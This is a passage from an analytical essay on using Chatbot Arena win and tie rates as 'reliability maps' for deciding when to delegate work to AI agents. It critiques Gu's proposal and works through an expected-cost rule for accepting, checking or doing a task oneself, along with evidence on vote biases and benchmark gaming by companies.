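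Before the work starts, the system shows the user the win rate, the tie rate and any safeguards as the reasons for the choice. It also logs the task type, the models, the safeguards and any repairs or handoffs. To protect privacy, Gu would keep as little of this as possible and let users have it deleted.

The procedure always gives the job to a model, even when the win rate is low. But one of the main purposes of a reliability map is to identify work that users should do themselves.

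Gu warns that high scores "can induce user over-reliance" and proposes countering this by disclosing the model's limitations and showing the safeguards when the tie rate passes the threshold. But ties count against a win rate, so very high scores require few ties. The safeguards are therefore least likely to appear beside the highest scores, where users have the most reason to stop checking.

### What Gu's tests can and cannot show

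Gu tested whether task types help predict votes and prompt difficulty but ran no user study, so there is no evidence yet on whether people who see the profile delegate better. The tests used single-turn prompts, with one request and one reply from each model, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps.

| Gu's test | Without task types | With task types |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outcome of a comparison (accuracy, higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.548 |
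| Predicting a prompt's difficulty from 1 to 10 (mean squared error, lower is better) | 2.567 | 2.463 |

In the first row, the statistical model predicts about seven more comparisons correctly in every thousand when it knows the task type. Its predictions also use the two answers, which don't exist when a user is deciding whom to give a task to. In the second row, the typical error (the square root of the figure shown) falls from about 1.60 points to 1.57. Gu removed only the task types for this comparison and kept the features describing who won, so the result doesn't show whether the tie rate itself predicts difficulty.

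The accuracy gain has a deeper problem. A capability profile is useful for choosing models only if different models win on different tasks, and the features that Gu lists can't reveal whether they do. Gu used logistic regression, which adds up a contribution from each feature. For a left-hand model A and a right-hand model B on task type c, it gives

log [P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = α(A) + β(B) + γ(c) + a term for the two answers

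The task type contributes γ(c) whichever models are competing. If poetry prompts favour the left-hand answer, they do so whether GPT-4 is on the left or the right. Since the site doesn't reserve one side for the better model, γ(c) should be close to zero. Task type can still help predict ties, which are more common on some types than others, and this may account for most of the gain.

The regression would need interaction terms to show whether, for example, GPT-4 is especially good at code. These terms give each combination of model and task type its own contribution, so 20 models and 30 task types would require 600 of them. Gu does present a chart in which the mix of winners differs between clusters. This comes closer to supporting the claim, but such differences can also arise by chance or from which models happened to be compared with each other.

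Chance could affect these win rates a good deal. Gu covers 20 models, as does a set of 33,000 conversations that Arena collected between April and June 2023 and later released. If Gu used that set, each of the 600 cells has about 110 comparisons on average, and a win rate of 45% in a cell of that size has a margin of error of about 9 points. The models would also be early ones, such as the first GPT-4 and Claude v1, answering as chatbots.

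### Why a raw win rate depends on the opponents

A chess player who wins 60% of games against beginners may be weaker than one who wins 40% against masters. Arena allows for this with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a strength, ξ, and predicts the probability that voters will prefer model A to model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

A model's chance of winning depends only on the difference in strength between it and its opponent. Equal models each win half the time, a model with a lead of 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 2 wins about 88%. The method then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one.

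In the invented example below, model X is stronger than model Y, but X is mostly compared with a strong opponent (strength 2) and Y mostly with a weak one (strength −1). There are no ties.

| Invented model | Strength | Wins against strong opponent | Wins against weak opponent | Share of comparisons against strong opponent | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 27% | 88% | 80% | 39% |
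| Y | 0 | 12% | 73% | 20% | 61% |

Gu's procedure would give the task to Y, although voters would prefer X's answer in 73% of direct comparisons between the two.

In Arena's data, some models face stronger opponents than others. Chiang and colleagues paired models of similar performance more often because the results of those comparisons were least certain. When they estimate strengths, they give less weight to votes on frequently shown pairs so that the choice of pairs doesn't distort the ranking. Gu's formula doesn't correct for this. Arena's April 2026 policy typically gives public models an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments, which should reduce the problem in newer data.

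The distortion matters less when a user compares one model's win rates across task types. The site doesn't choose opponents to suit the prompt, so a model should face a similar mix of opponents on poetry and on code. Even then, a low win rate on code may mean only that those opponents are good at code.

### A separate ranking for every prompt

One remedy would be to estimate Bradley-Terry strengths separately for each task type, but *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that votes would quickly run short. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts are queries in the database language SQL, and a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so ranking models on SQL alone would take around a million votes in total. A narrower category, such as joining SQL tables, would take more.

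Frick and colleagues instead train a language model to estimate the strengths from the prompt. They start with a small language model and replace the part that produces words with one that produces a strength for each of 130 models. They train it on up to 1.5 million votes so that its strengths, put into the Bradley-Terry formula, predict which answer people preferred. The trained model can then rank all 130 models for a new prompt without running any of them. To rank models for a task type, they combine the predictions for many prompts. With 100 to 250 prompts, the result comes close to a ranking fitted directly to the votes for that task type.

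Because every strength can change with the prompt, this method can represent what Gu's regression leaves out. Frick and colleagues also put it to a more demanding test by using it as a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model it ranks highest. They entered four versions on Chatbot Arena in January 2025, and all four scored above the best single model available to them. The best version led by 25 points, equivalent on Arena's scale to winning about 54% of decisive votes against that model. The lead is modest and is the best of four results, but a router can beat its best model only if other models do better on some prompts. The router tended to send mathematics to OpenAI's o1 and creative writing to Google's Gemini.

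The router also beat every single model in its pool on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, so learning from votes helped it pick models that answer correctly as well as ones people prefer. Arena has since built a router called Max from more than five million votes. But a router can improve results without teaching users where each model is weak, so its success doesn't show that displaying such figures would help anyone judge when to rely on a model.

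Frick and colleagues also found a use for the "both are bad" votes. They add an imaginary bad model with a strength of zero, and set the probability of a "both are bad" vote at

1 / (1 + e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B))

where θ_A and θ_B are the two models' strengths on the prompt. Two models of strength 0 would get this vote a third of the time, and two of strength 2 about 6% of the time. A strength now says something about how acceptable a model's answers are, not just how they compare with another model's.

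But voters' idea of an acceptable answer changes. Chen and colleagues looked at 14 pairs of unchanged models that voters saw often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The rise also appeared when they followed the same voter over time, so they conclude that voters had become pickier. Voters still agreed about which model was better. Across all the unchanged pairs, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

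This also affects Gu's win rates if "both are bad" votes stay in the denominator. For two evenly matched models, a rise of that size would lower each one's win rate by about 4 points even if neither model changed. A profile that mixes votes from different years could therefore make a model look worse on a task type just because more of its votes on that type were recent.

### Later profiles, and profiles of agents

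A model that gives good answers in a chat may still be poor at carrying out a long task. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) profiles 15 model services by their capabilities on benchmarks and by how they operate during a task, including how they choose actions and recover from errors. The benchmark profile helps predict the operating profile, but the models rank differently on the two, so a map for agents needs measurements of agents carrying out tasks.

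Several recent systems for choosing models or agents use records of past tasks instead of people's votes. *RouteAlign* (2026) groups each model's scores on earlier tasks by capability and difficulty. For a new task, it weights those scores by how much the task needs each capability. If a task is 70% calculation and 30% reading, and a model averages 0.6 and 0.9 on those at the right difficulty, its estimated score is 0.69. *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that learns from how often a model succeeds in repeated attempts at the same query.

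*EMS* (2026) scores each agent by how often it agreed with a group of agents' final answer on similar questions. With little evidence, the formula pulls the score towards one half, so an agent that agreed on two out of two questions doesn't get 100%. This adjustment is sensible for a map with little data in each cell, but it doesn't stop an agent from scoring well by sharing the group's mistakes.

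Arena itself dropped pairwise votes when it began to rank agents. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which randomly assigns models to people's real tasks, such as writing software or analysing finances, and records what happens. It started with five signals:

- whether the user marked the task a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent carried out corrections to the user's satisfaction
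- how quickly it recovered from failed commands
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

Arena revised the signals and their definitions in November 2026.

In August 2026 Arena split the ranking into Code, Chat and Work, after analysing more than 1.7 million sessions. The order of the models differed between categories. Claude Opus 5 (High) led overall and in Work, but GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) led in Code. Claude Opus 4.7 (High) was eighth overall and third in Chat, while some models that did fairly well in Code fell more than 20 places in Chat. Because there are only three categories, each has far more data than Gu's cells probably had, but Work is broad, covering everything from planning to professional research.

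These rankings come much closer to a reliability map for agents than votes on single replies do, but the headline figure is still relative. Arena calls it "net improvement", the difference between a model's results and those of a baseline mix of models. Someone deciding whether to check the agent's work would want to know the model's own success rate. On the success signal alone, an improvement of 8 points could mean that users marked 70% of the model's tasks as successful against 62% for the baseline, or 30% against 22%.

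## Which reliability figure a delegation decision needs

An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks of a given kind may be worth using if the user checks its work. If it succeeds on only 30%, the user may do better to work alone. The success rate at which delegation becomes worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much effort it takes to find and fix one.

### Accept the work or check it

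The user can do the task, delegate it and accept the result, or delegate it and check the result. Comparing the two ways of delegating requires five quantities. The values here are invented, and losses are in minutes of the user's time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the agent does the task correctly | varies |
| L | Loss from an error that gets through | 60 or 600 minutes |
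| v | Cost of checking | 5 minutes |
| d | Chance that a check finds the error, if there is one | 0.8 |
| r | Cost of repairing an error after finding it | 30 minutes |

Accepting the work costs nothing if it is right and L if it is wrong. On average, that comes to

(1 − p)L

Checking always costs v. If the work is wrong, the user either finds the error and pays r to repair it, or misses it and loses L. The average cost is

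v + (1 − p)[dr + (1 − d)L]

Accepting is cheaper when the first expression is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

(1 − p)d(L − r) < v

The left side is what a check saves on average: the chance that there is an error and the user finds it, multiplied by the benefit of repairing it. As long as L is greater than r, the user should accept the work unchecked when

p > 1 − v / [d(L − r)]

The right side is the acceptance threshold. If repairing an error would be as burdensome as the error itself, there is no reason to look for errors.

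Suppose the agent adds up travel costs. If the total is for an internal estimate, a mistake might take an hour to sort out later, and the threshold is 1 − 5/(0.8 × 30), or about 79%. If the total goes into a bid to a client, a mistake might take ten hours to sort out, and the threshold is 1 − 5/(0.8 × 570), or about 99%.

A map cell that shows 95% therefore justifies accepting the estimate unchecked but checking the bid. The user loses an average of 3 minutes by accepting the estimate and 6.8 by checking it. For the bid, the averages are 30 minutes for accepting and 12.2 for checking.

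*Human versus automation in responding to failures*, which predates language models, gives an expected-value criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It includes false alarms, which the rule above leaves out. If the user wrongly "repairs" 5% of correct work, spending 30 minutes each time, checking is less worthwhile and the threshold for the estimate drops from 79% to about 75%.

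### When to keep the task

Let s be the cost of doing the task oneself, including the average loss from one's own mistakes. Delegating and checking is cheaper than that when

p > 1 − (s − v) / [dr + (1 − d)L]

Take a user who needs 30 minutes for the task, makes no mistakes, and repairs the agent's errors by starting again, so that s and r are both 30. When an error costs 60 minutes, this user should work alone if the agent's success rate is below 31%, check its work between 31% and 79%, and accept it above 79%. When an error costs 600 minutes, the boundaries move to 83% and 99%. Applied to the four success rates in the invented office described earlier, the rule gives these choices:

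| Agent's success rate | If an error costs 60 minutes | If an error costs 600 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Data files, 95% | Accept | Check |
| Routine letters, 80% | Accept | Do it yourself |
| Contract summaries, 55% | Check | Do it yourself |
| Invoices, 30% | Do it yourself | Do it yourself |

An 80% success rate isn't good enough even with a check, because the check misses a fifth of the errors, so a letter that passes still has a 4.8% chance of being wrong. At 600 minutes lost per error, that is an average loss of 29 minutes, about as long as it takes to write the letter. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that can verify a stored fact before acting on it. If acting on a false fact would do enough harm, the agent shouldn't act even after the check confirms the fact, so checking is a waste.

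Less skilled users should delegate more. If someone gets a tenth of these tasks wrong, their errors add an average of 60 minutes to each task they do themselves, which raises both s and r to 90. Checking the agent's work is then the better choice once the agent's reliability reaches 56%, rather than 83%, assuming they spot the agent's errors as well as a more skilled user would.

In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts estimated that the tasks took them 404 minutes on average. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. The researchers calculated how long an expert would need to try a model once, review the result, and do the whole task if it wasn't good enough. This would be slower than working without a model if the expert used GPT-4o, but about 12% faster with GPT-5.

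Their formula is the rule above with a perfect check (d = 1) and a repair that means starting again (r = s). The condition for delegating then becomes p > v/s, and v/s is about 27% with their average times. For p they used the rate at which experts preferred the model's work to a human expert's. They acknowledge that the formula leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes.

Checking can be the best option at some success rate only if v is less than sd(1 − r/L), which is 12 minutes when an error loses the user 60 minutes. If a check takes 15 minutes, the user should accept the work unchecked when p is above 50% and do the task themselves when it is below. An improvement from 49% to 51% would then take the user from doing all the work to accepting all of it unchecked. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar abrupt switches in a model where workers also choose how thoroughly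 to check.

For some work, checking the output may already take more effort than doing the work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more concentration than writing one, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's reasoning. The GDPval reviewers needed only about a quarter of the time it took to do the work, but they were judging its quality, and searching for every error might take longer.

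### What p, L and d have to describe

The rule needs an absolute probability of success, which a win rate against other models doesn't supply.

The probability must also apply to the task at hand. Suppose the cell that mixes current and outdated wiki pages shows 95%, but the agent gets 99% right on current pages and 59% on outdated ones, which make up a tenth of the pages. With a threshold of 79%, a user who saw only the 95% would accept every answer, when they should accept those from current pages and check the rest.

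Long tasks need their own figure too. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten dependent steps correctly about 60% of the time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used step-by-step probabilities to schedule checks during a task. In a simulation with 48 participants, these checks cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them.

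The severity of failures matters as much as their frequency. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", while about 3% were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. Rare disasters can account for most of the average loss. If 97% of an agent's failures waste 60 minutes each and 3% waste 6,000, the average is 238 minutes, and the acceptance threshold rises from 79% to 97%, which a map of failure rates alone would not show.

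A delegation decision also depends on whether the user would notice an error. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, argues that buyers should ask vendors whether a tool signals its own mistakes and whether they can trace its citations, because accuracy alone doesn't determine how much reviewing the firm must do. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, eight people supervised agents in 40 trials and failed to identify an error in five of them. Two of the five involved hotel bookings, where it was unclear what counted as wrong. In the other three, from a cooking game, people saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake.

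Checking is less useful when errors are hard to see, but the work is no safer. If a check finds only 30% of errors and each error loses the user 600 minutes, checking is the best choice only when the agent's success rate is between 94% and 97%. Below that range, it is better for users to do the task themselves.

Users can't assume that the agent has already found its errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work by typing commands. The agents almost always checked their own work, but many errors survived, and the agents repaired only about half of those they detected. Because these checks happen before the user sees the result, p should include their effect. The checks may also lower d if the surviving errors are the less obvious ones.

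Making checks quicker can reduce unchecked acceptance even if the agent stays the same. Cutting the check from 5 minutes to 1 raises the threshold for the travel estimate from 79% to 96%, so the user should check even work from a 95% cell. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses a similar argument to explain why earlier studies found no benefit from showing people an AI's explanations. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have no new reason to engage with it.

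### A map is worth the decisions it changes

Without a map, the user in the invented office expects a 65% success rate on every task. If each error wastes 60 minutes, they would therefore check everything, which takes a total of 7,040 minutes over 400 tasks (100 of each type). If they knew the true rate for each type, they would accept the data files and letters unchecked, check the contracts and do the invoices themselves, which takes a total of 6,620 minutes.

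The map saves seven hours, all but 40 minutes of it on the data files. Learning that the agent succeeds on 55% of contracts saves no time, because the user would have checked them anyway. A more precise figure would help only if it crossed a threshold and so changed the user's decision. The map does change the decision for letters, because the agent's 80% success rate is just above the 79% threshold. But this close to the threshold, accepting the letters takes nearly as long on average as checking them, so the change saves little time.

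A wrong figure can waste more time than the correct ones save. If the map showed 95% for contracts, the user would accept them all and spend an average of 27 minutes on each instead of 21. Over 100 contracts that adds 580 minutes, more than the whole map saves.

When an error wastes 600 minutes, a user who expects 65% reliability should do every task alone. The map would save this user about 30 hours, all from delegating the data files and checking them. In this case it reduces disuse but not overreliance.

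### Errors worth accepting

In the cheaper case, the map saves time even though more errors get through. The user who checks everything misses 28 of the agent's 140 failures, while the user with the map lets 34 through: 5 in data files, 20 in letters and 9 in contracts. Someone who judged the map by counting accepted errors would conclude that it made overreliance worse.

Overreliance, as defined earlier, includes accepting work that turns out to be wrong. That definition describes the outcome, but it is too harsh a standard for judging the decision. Lee and See report that Moray made the same allowance when he defended people who check reliable equipment less often. Even someone whose monitoring is optimal, or "eutactic", will miss some failures, and a researcher who counts only the misses will mistake good judgement for complacency.

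That defence needs testing against actual losses. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned losses to the ways people divided their attention in a flight simulation, and applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it in a way that led to greater losses, which suggests that at least some of their inattention was a mistake. The best strategy in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the acceptance rule it changes with reliability. The verdict on a user therefore depends partly on which losses the modeller includes.

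Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, separates bad luck from bad decisions by measuring regret, the value a user loses by not choosing the best available option. Biswas gives simulated users the same three options and scores overreliance by how wrong their accepted answers are. Suppose an AI's answers are right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and accepting them unchecked is the best policy. A user who follows that policy has an average overreliance score of 0.15 and no regret.

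Overreliance scores and regret can rank situations differently. On hard tasks, Biswas's simulated users had a higher overreliance score with a poor AI (0.28) than with a good one (0.12), but lower regret (0.17 versus 0.44). They accepted worse answers from the poor AI but lost less by doing so, because they wouldn't have done much better alone.

### Where the rule breaks down

Users seldom know L. They can, however, turn the rule around and ask how costly an error would have to be before checking paid off:

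L > r + v / [d(1 − p)]

With the values used above, the answer is about an hour for an 80% cell, two and a half hours for a 95% cell and eleven hours for a 99% cell. Most people can tell whether they would lose more than two and a half hours to a mistake, even if they can't say exactly how much. The method is less help when a mistake might do no harm or might lead to a lawsuit.

The loss may also fall on someone else. If an error loses the user one hour and a client nine, the user's own threshold is 79%, but the threshold that counts both losses is 99%. If the agent is 95% reliable, a user who considers only their own time will accept work that somebody ought to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar incentive for firms to deploy unchecked work as automation gets cheaper faster than verification does, which lets hidden risks build up. A reliability map can't fix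 this, because the user may already understand the figures.

Colleagues can also influence the decision. In Biswas's simulations, overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 when simulated users became more inclined to accept answers unchecked after seeing peers do so.

The rule is also applied to one task at a time, as if errors were independent. An agent that misreads one supplier's date format may get every invoice from that supplier wrong, and a hundred wrong payments in one afternoon could cost far more than a hundred separate mistakes over a year. Checkers' errors can also be correlated. Two checkers that each find 80% of errors will together find 96% if their misses are independent, but only 80% if they miss the same errors.

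In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), researchers planted defects, such as an outdated snapshot, in 24 dossiers of evidence from network tasks. Two checkers built on different OpenAI models accepted all 24, while a simple rule-based program, which the researchers had written for exactly those defects, rejected them all. This suggests that using a second model as an auditor, as Gu proposes, could reassure users without catching much.

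Finally, d changes with practice. People who stop doing a kind of work gradually lose the skill to do it and some of their ability to recognise when someone else has done it badly. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that the more advanced an industrial control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. If disuse lowers a user's d from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold for the travel estimate falls from 79% to 67%. The rule then favours checking less, which gives the user even less practice.

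## Whether a win rate tells users what they need

Suppose the office with the invented success rates can choose between two models, A and B, and asks people to compare their answers as Arena's visitors do. Unlike real voters, these people always know which answers are correct. They vote for the correct answer when only one is correct and declare a tie otherwise. The models make errors independently.

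On invoices, A is right 30% of the time and B 10%. A wins when it is right and B is wrong, which happens in 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of comparisons. B wins 7%, and the other 66% are ties. On data files, both models are right 95% of the time. Each wins 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of comparisons, and about 90% are ties.

| Task type (invented) | A right | B right | A wins | B wins | Ties, both right | Ties, both wrong |
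|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling invoices | 30% | 10% | 27% | 7% | 3% | 63% |
| Reformatting data files | 95% | 95% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 90.25% | 0.25% |

A usually gets invoices wrong and nearly always gets data files right, yet its win rate is almost six times as high on invoices. The tie rate is misleading too. If Gu's system added safeguards when the tie rate was above 75%, it would bring in an auditor for the data files and let A do the invoices alone.

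### When win rates do follow success

If A is right with probability p and B with probability q, A wins p(1 − q) of the comparisons. When q is the same for every task, A's win rate is proportional to its success rate. Against an opponent that is right half the time on every task, A would win 15% of comparisons on invoices and 47.5% on data files, which correctly ranks the two tasks by A's success rate.

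But a task that is hard for one model is often hard for others too. If A and B are equally good at each task, the formula becomes p(1 − p), where p is their shared success rate. This rises until p reaches 50% and then falls, so A has the same win rate when both models are right 5% of the time as when both are right 95% of the time.

Shared errors lower win rates further. If B gets an invoice right only when A does too, A's win rate on invoices drops from 27% to 20%, though neither model has become less accurate. If the two models fail on the same data files, neither model wins on any data file.

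Forcing voters to choose doesn't help much. If they tossed a coin whenever they would have declared a tie, A would win 60% of comparisons on invoices and 50% on data files, so it would still look better at invoices.

Votes are much more informative within a single task type. There, the difference between A's and B's win rates equals the difference between their success rates, even if their errors are related. On invoices, the win rates are 27% and 7% and the success rates are 30% and 10%, so both differences are 20 points. With voters like these, a profile ranks the models correctly and measures the gap between them.

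Win and tie rates don't show how often either model is right. Suppose model A gets 30% of invoices right, model B gets 10% right, and their errors are independent. A would win 27% of comparisons, B would win 7%, and 66% would be ties. The rates would be the same if A got 90% right and B got 70%.

### Good ties and bad ties

When the success rates are 30% and 10%, almost all the ties are pairs of wrong answers, while at 90% and 70% almost all are pairs of right ones. Arena's voters can record this difference because they can choose "both are bad" instead of a tie. With the idealised voters, A's success rate is exactly its wins plus the ties in which both answers are right: 27 + 3 = 30% for invoices and 4.75 + 90.25 = 95% for data files.

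Gu doesn't use this information. If the "both are bad" votes are among those labelled "invalid", the profile leaves out the clearest sign that every available model is failing.

Wins plus plain ties would be a better measure for each cell of a map than wins alone, but with real voters it still would not be a success rate. People may call two mediocre answers a tie because neither is bad enough to reject. Chen and colleagues also found that people's idea of "bad" shifts over time.

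Ties also depend on which models the site pairs. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that 44% of comparisons between versions of the same model ended in a tie, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Pairs of models with more similar wording also tied more often, which counts against Gu's reading of a high tie rate as a sign that models disagree.

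Pairs of models differ too much in how often they tie for a single tie setting to describe them all. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted standard statistical models with one such setting to Arena's votes and got errors of more than 10% on ties. When they let the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair, the errors fell about a hundredfold. A task type's tie rate could therefore cross Gu's threshold because several versions of one model had joined the site, even if the task had not changed.

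### Near-equal models and changing opponents

Users can learn even less about quality from win rates among the leading models, because those rates are close to one half. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on Arena in March 2026. Anthropic's model, at 1,503, would be expected to win about 53% of decisive votes against OpenAI's, at 1,481. The win rate would be much the same whether the models were all excellent at a task or all poor at it.

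The opponents also change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Arena had quietly and almost entirely stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though its official list of retired models had only 47 names. A win rate from 2024 therefore describes success against that year's opponents, many of which are now gone.

Bradley-Terry scores, which allow for the strength of opponents, remove only some of this distortion. Bakshi and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3. Based on their results against other models, the larger should have won 60.3% of decisive votes against the smaller, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them. The researchers expected this from choice theory. When two answers are nearly alike, people judge them on the few details that differ, so a small advantage counts for more. The proposed correction hardly changes the ranking, so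 the problem matters mainly to someone who needs the actual odds, such as a user wondering how much better a new version is than the old one.

A few votes can decide which model ranks first. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones and found that reversing three, or deleting five, changed the top model. Random changes of similar size barely moved the overall ranking, so a few careless voters are not a serious problem. But Gu's system gives each task to the model with the highest win rate, and in a cell with only about a hundred comparisons per model, even fewer votes may determine which model gets the task.

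### Preference and correctness

The voters in the example know which answers are correct. Real visitors to Arena know what they wanted from a prompt, but they often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and Chiang and colleagues found that they miss some factual errors.

Voters who can't judge correctness can still choose by appearance, and appearance can matter even to voters who can judge correctness. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time, and a second is right 70% of the time but gives better-looking answers. Voters choose the correct answer when only one is correct, and the better-looking answer otherwise. The second model wins 76% of the votes, because both answers are right or both are wrong in 62% of comparisons. If voters spot the error in only half of the comparisons with one wrong answer, and go by appearance in the rest, the second model wins 88%.

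Experts also mix appearance and accuracy when they judge models' work. In GDPval, a benchmark by Patwardhan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest overall with professional judges. It did especially well on aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, including following instructions and calculating correctly. A user who wanted a spreadsheet with the right totals might have been better served by GPT-5, despite its lower overall score.

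Patwardhan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a prompt that told it to check its work thoroughly, especially its formatting. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also asked for checks on correctness, so better formatting may not account for the whole gain. Professionals can reasonably prefer readable PDFs, but a user would be mistaken to take the higher win rate as a reason to stop checking the sums.

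A more recent pair of models shows how far the measures can diverge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Measure | Change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Hallucination rate on a test of knowledge | Down from 92% to 51% |
| Accuracy on the same test | Up 4 points |
| Business workflows in simulated apps | Up from 60% to 69% |
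| Long office projects: fixed checks and quality of analysis | Up |
| Long office projects: quality of presentation | Down |
| Pairwise comparisons on GDPval tasks | Down about 45 points |

On the usual scale for such ratings, a 45-point lead means that judges would prefer the older model's work in about 56% of decisive comparisons. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that the newer model was less dependable, although it makes things up far less. Astra averaged 24 turns per GDPval task and Sol averaged 45, so Astra may have handed in less complete work, and the judges may have preferred Sol's for that reason rather than for its polish.

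Training on voters' choices can raise a model's win rate without improving much else. Singh and colleagues trained copies of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra Arena data helped little on other tasks. This was one experiment on small models, but any developer with a lot of Arena data could do the same. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena data.

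### What a voter cannot see an agent do

A vote on finished work also leaves out what happened along the way. An agent that updates a customer's address might also delete another customer's record, and its final message could look the same as that of an agent that did no damage. The business-workflow test in the table above checks for such harm. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a program inspects the simulated apps after the agent has finished. The agent gets credit for the objectives it met, but it scores zero for the whole task if it broke anything it should have left alone.

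Votes on single replies are a poorer guide to the work people delegate when the job is long or vague. In GDPval, models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and fell steadily as tasks got longer. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data in the attached files, GPT-5 did worse. A request like "do the March invoices" is closer to the shortened instructions than to the full ones.

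### Which models reach the vote

Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions there in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions of the model are identical, because each score contains some luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing many versions, but their figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The live experiment is better evidence that the effect exists,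 though it doesn't show how much any company gained.

Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, as they acknowledge. They also accept that providers have good reasons to test a model privately before its release. Arena's operators disputed the paper, arguing that a provider isn't treated unfairly just because another chooses to submit more models. That may answer the complaint about fairness, but the best of several noisy scores is still a biased measurement. Publishing all the scores, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would remove that bias.

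The same inflation occurs inside a capability profile even when nobody is trying to game it. If 20 models each have a true win rate of 40% on a task type, and each is measured on 110 comparisons, the highest measured win rate will be about 49% on average by chance alone. Gu's system would choose the model with the highest rate and show the user 49% as the reason.

### What votes are good for

One advantage of preferences over answer keys is that they are easy to collect and can cover a wide range of questions. According to Ameli and colleagues, Arena collected more than two million votes on over 150 models in its first year, and people could ask whatever they chose. By contrast, a GDPval comparison took an expert more than an hour on average.

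Votes also cover tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a condolence letter, whose quality depends on how the reader takes it. For such tasks, a preference is close to what the user wants to know, though the voters' taste may differ from the recipient's.

Comparisons can also separate models that all get nearly full marks on a test, because judges can still say which of two good reports is better. Patwardhan and colleagues chose win rate as their main measure partly because they can replace the human baseline with a stronger one as models improve.

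Votes are most useful for choosing which model to use. In the opening example, the difference between the two win rates equaled the difference in success rates, which is all a system needs to choose between A and B. Frick and colleagues' router, which learned from votes, picked models that did better even on questions with checkable answers. A company choosing a model to buy for drafting letters could reasonably start from a win rate.

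The defence fails when the user is deciding whether to rely on a model at all, rather than which model to use. In the example, A is the better model for invoices, but its success rate is 30%, so the user should still do them by hand. A map built to reduce overreliance has to help users decide whether to rely on a model.

### GDPval and the human yardstick

A win rate is more informative when every model is compared with the same opponent. GDPval compares each model's work with that of human professionals in 44 occupations. The graders come from the same occupation as the professional and don't know who or what produced each piece of work. An office manager may learn more from hearing that a model's work is as good as an accountant's than from hearing that it is better than other chatbots' work.

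The arithmetic of the opening example shows why this helps. Let h be the chance that the professional's work is correct and p the chance that the model's is. If graders judge only correctness and errors are independent, the model wins or ties unless the professional is right and the model is wrong. The rate of wins or ties is then

1 − h(1 − p)

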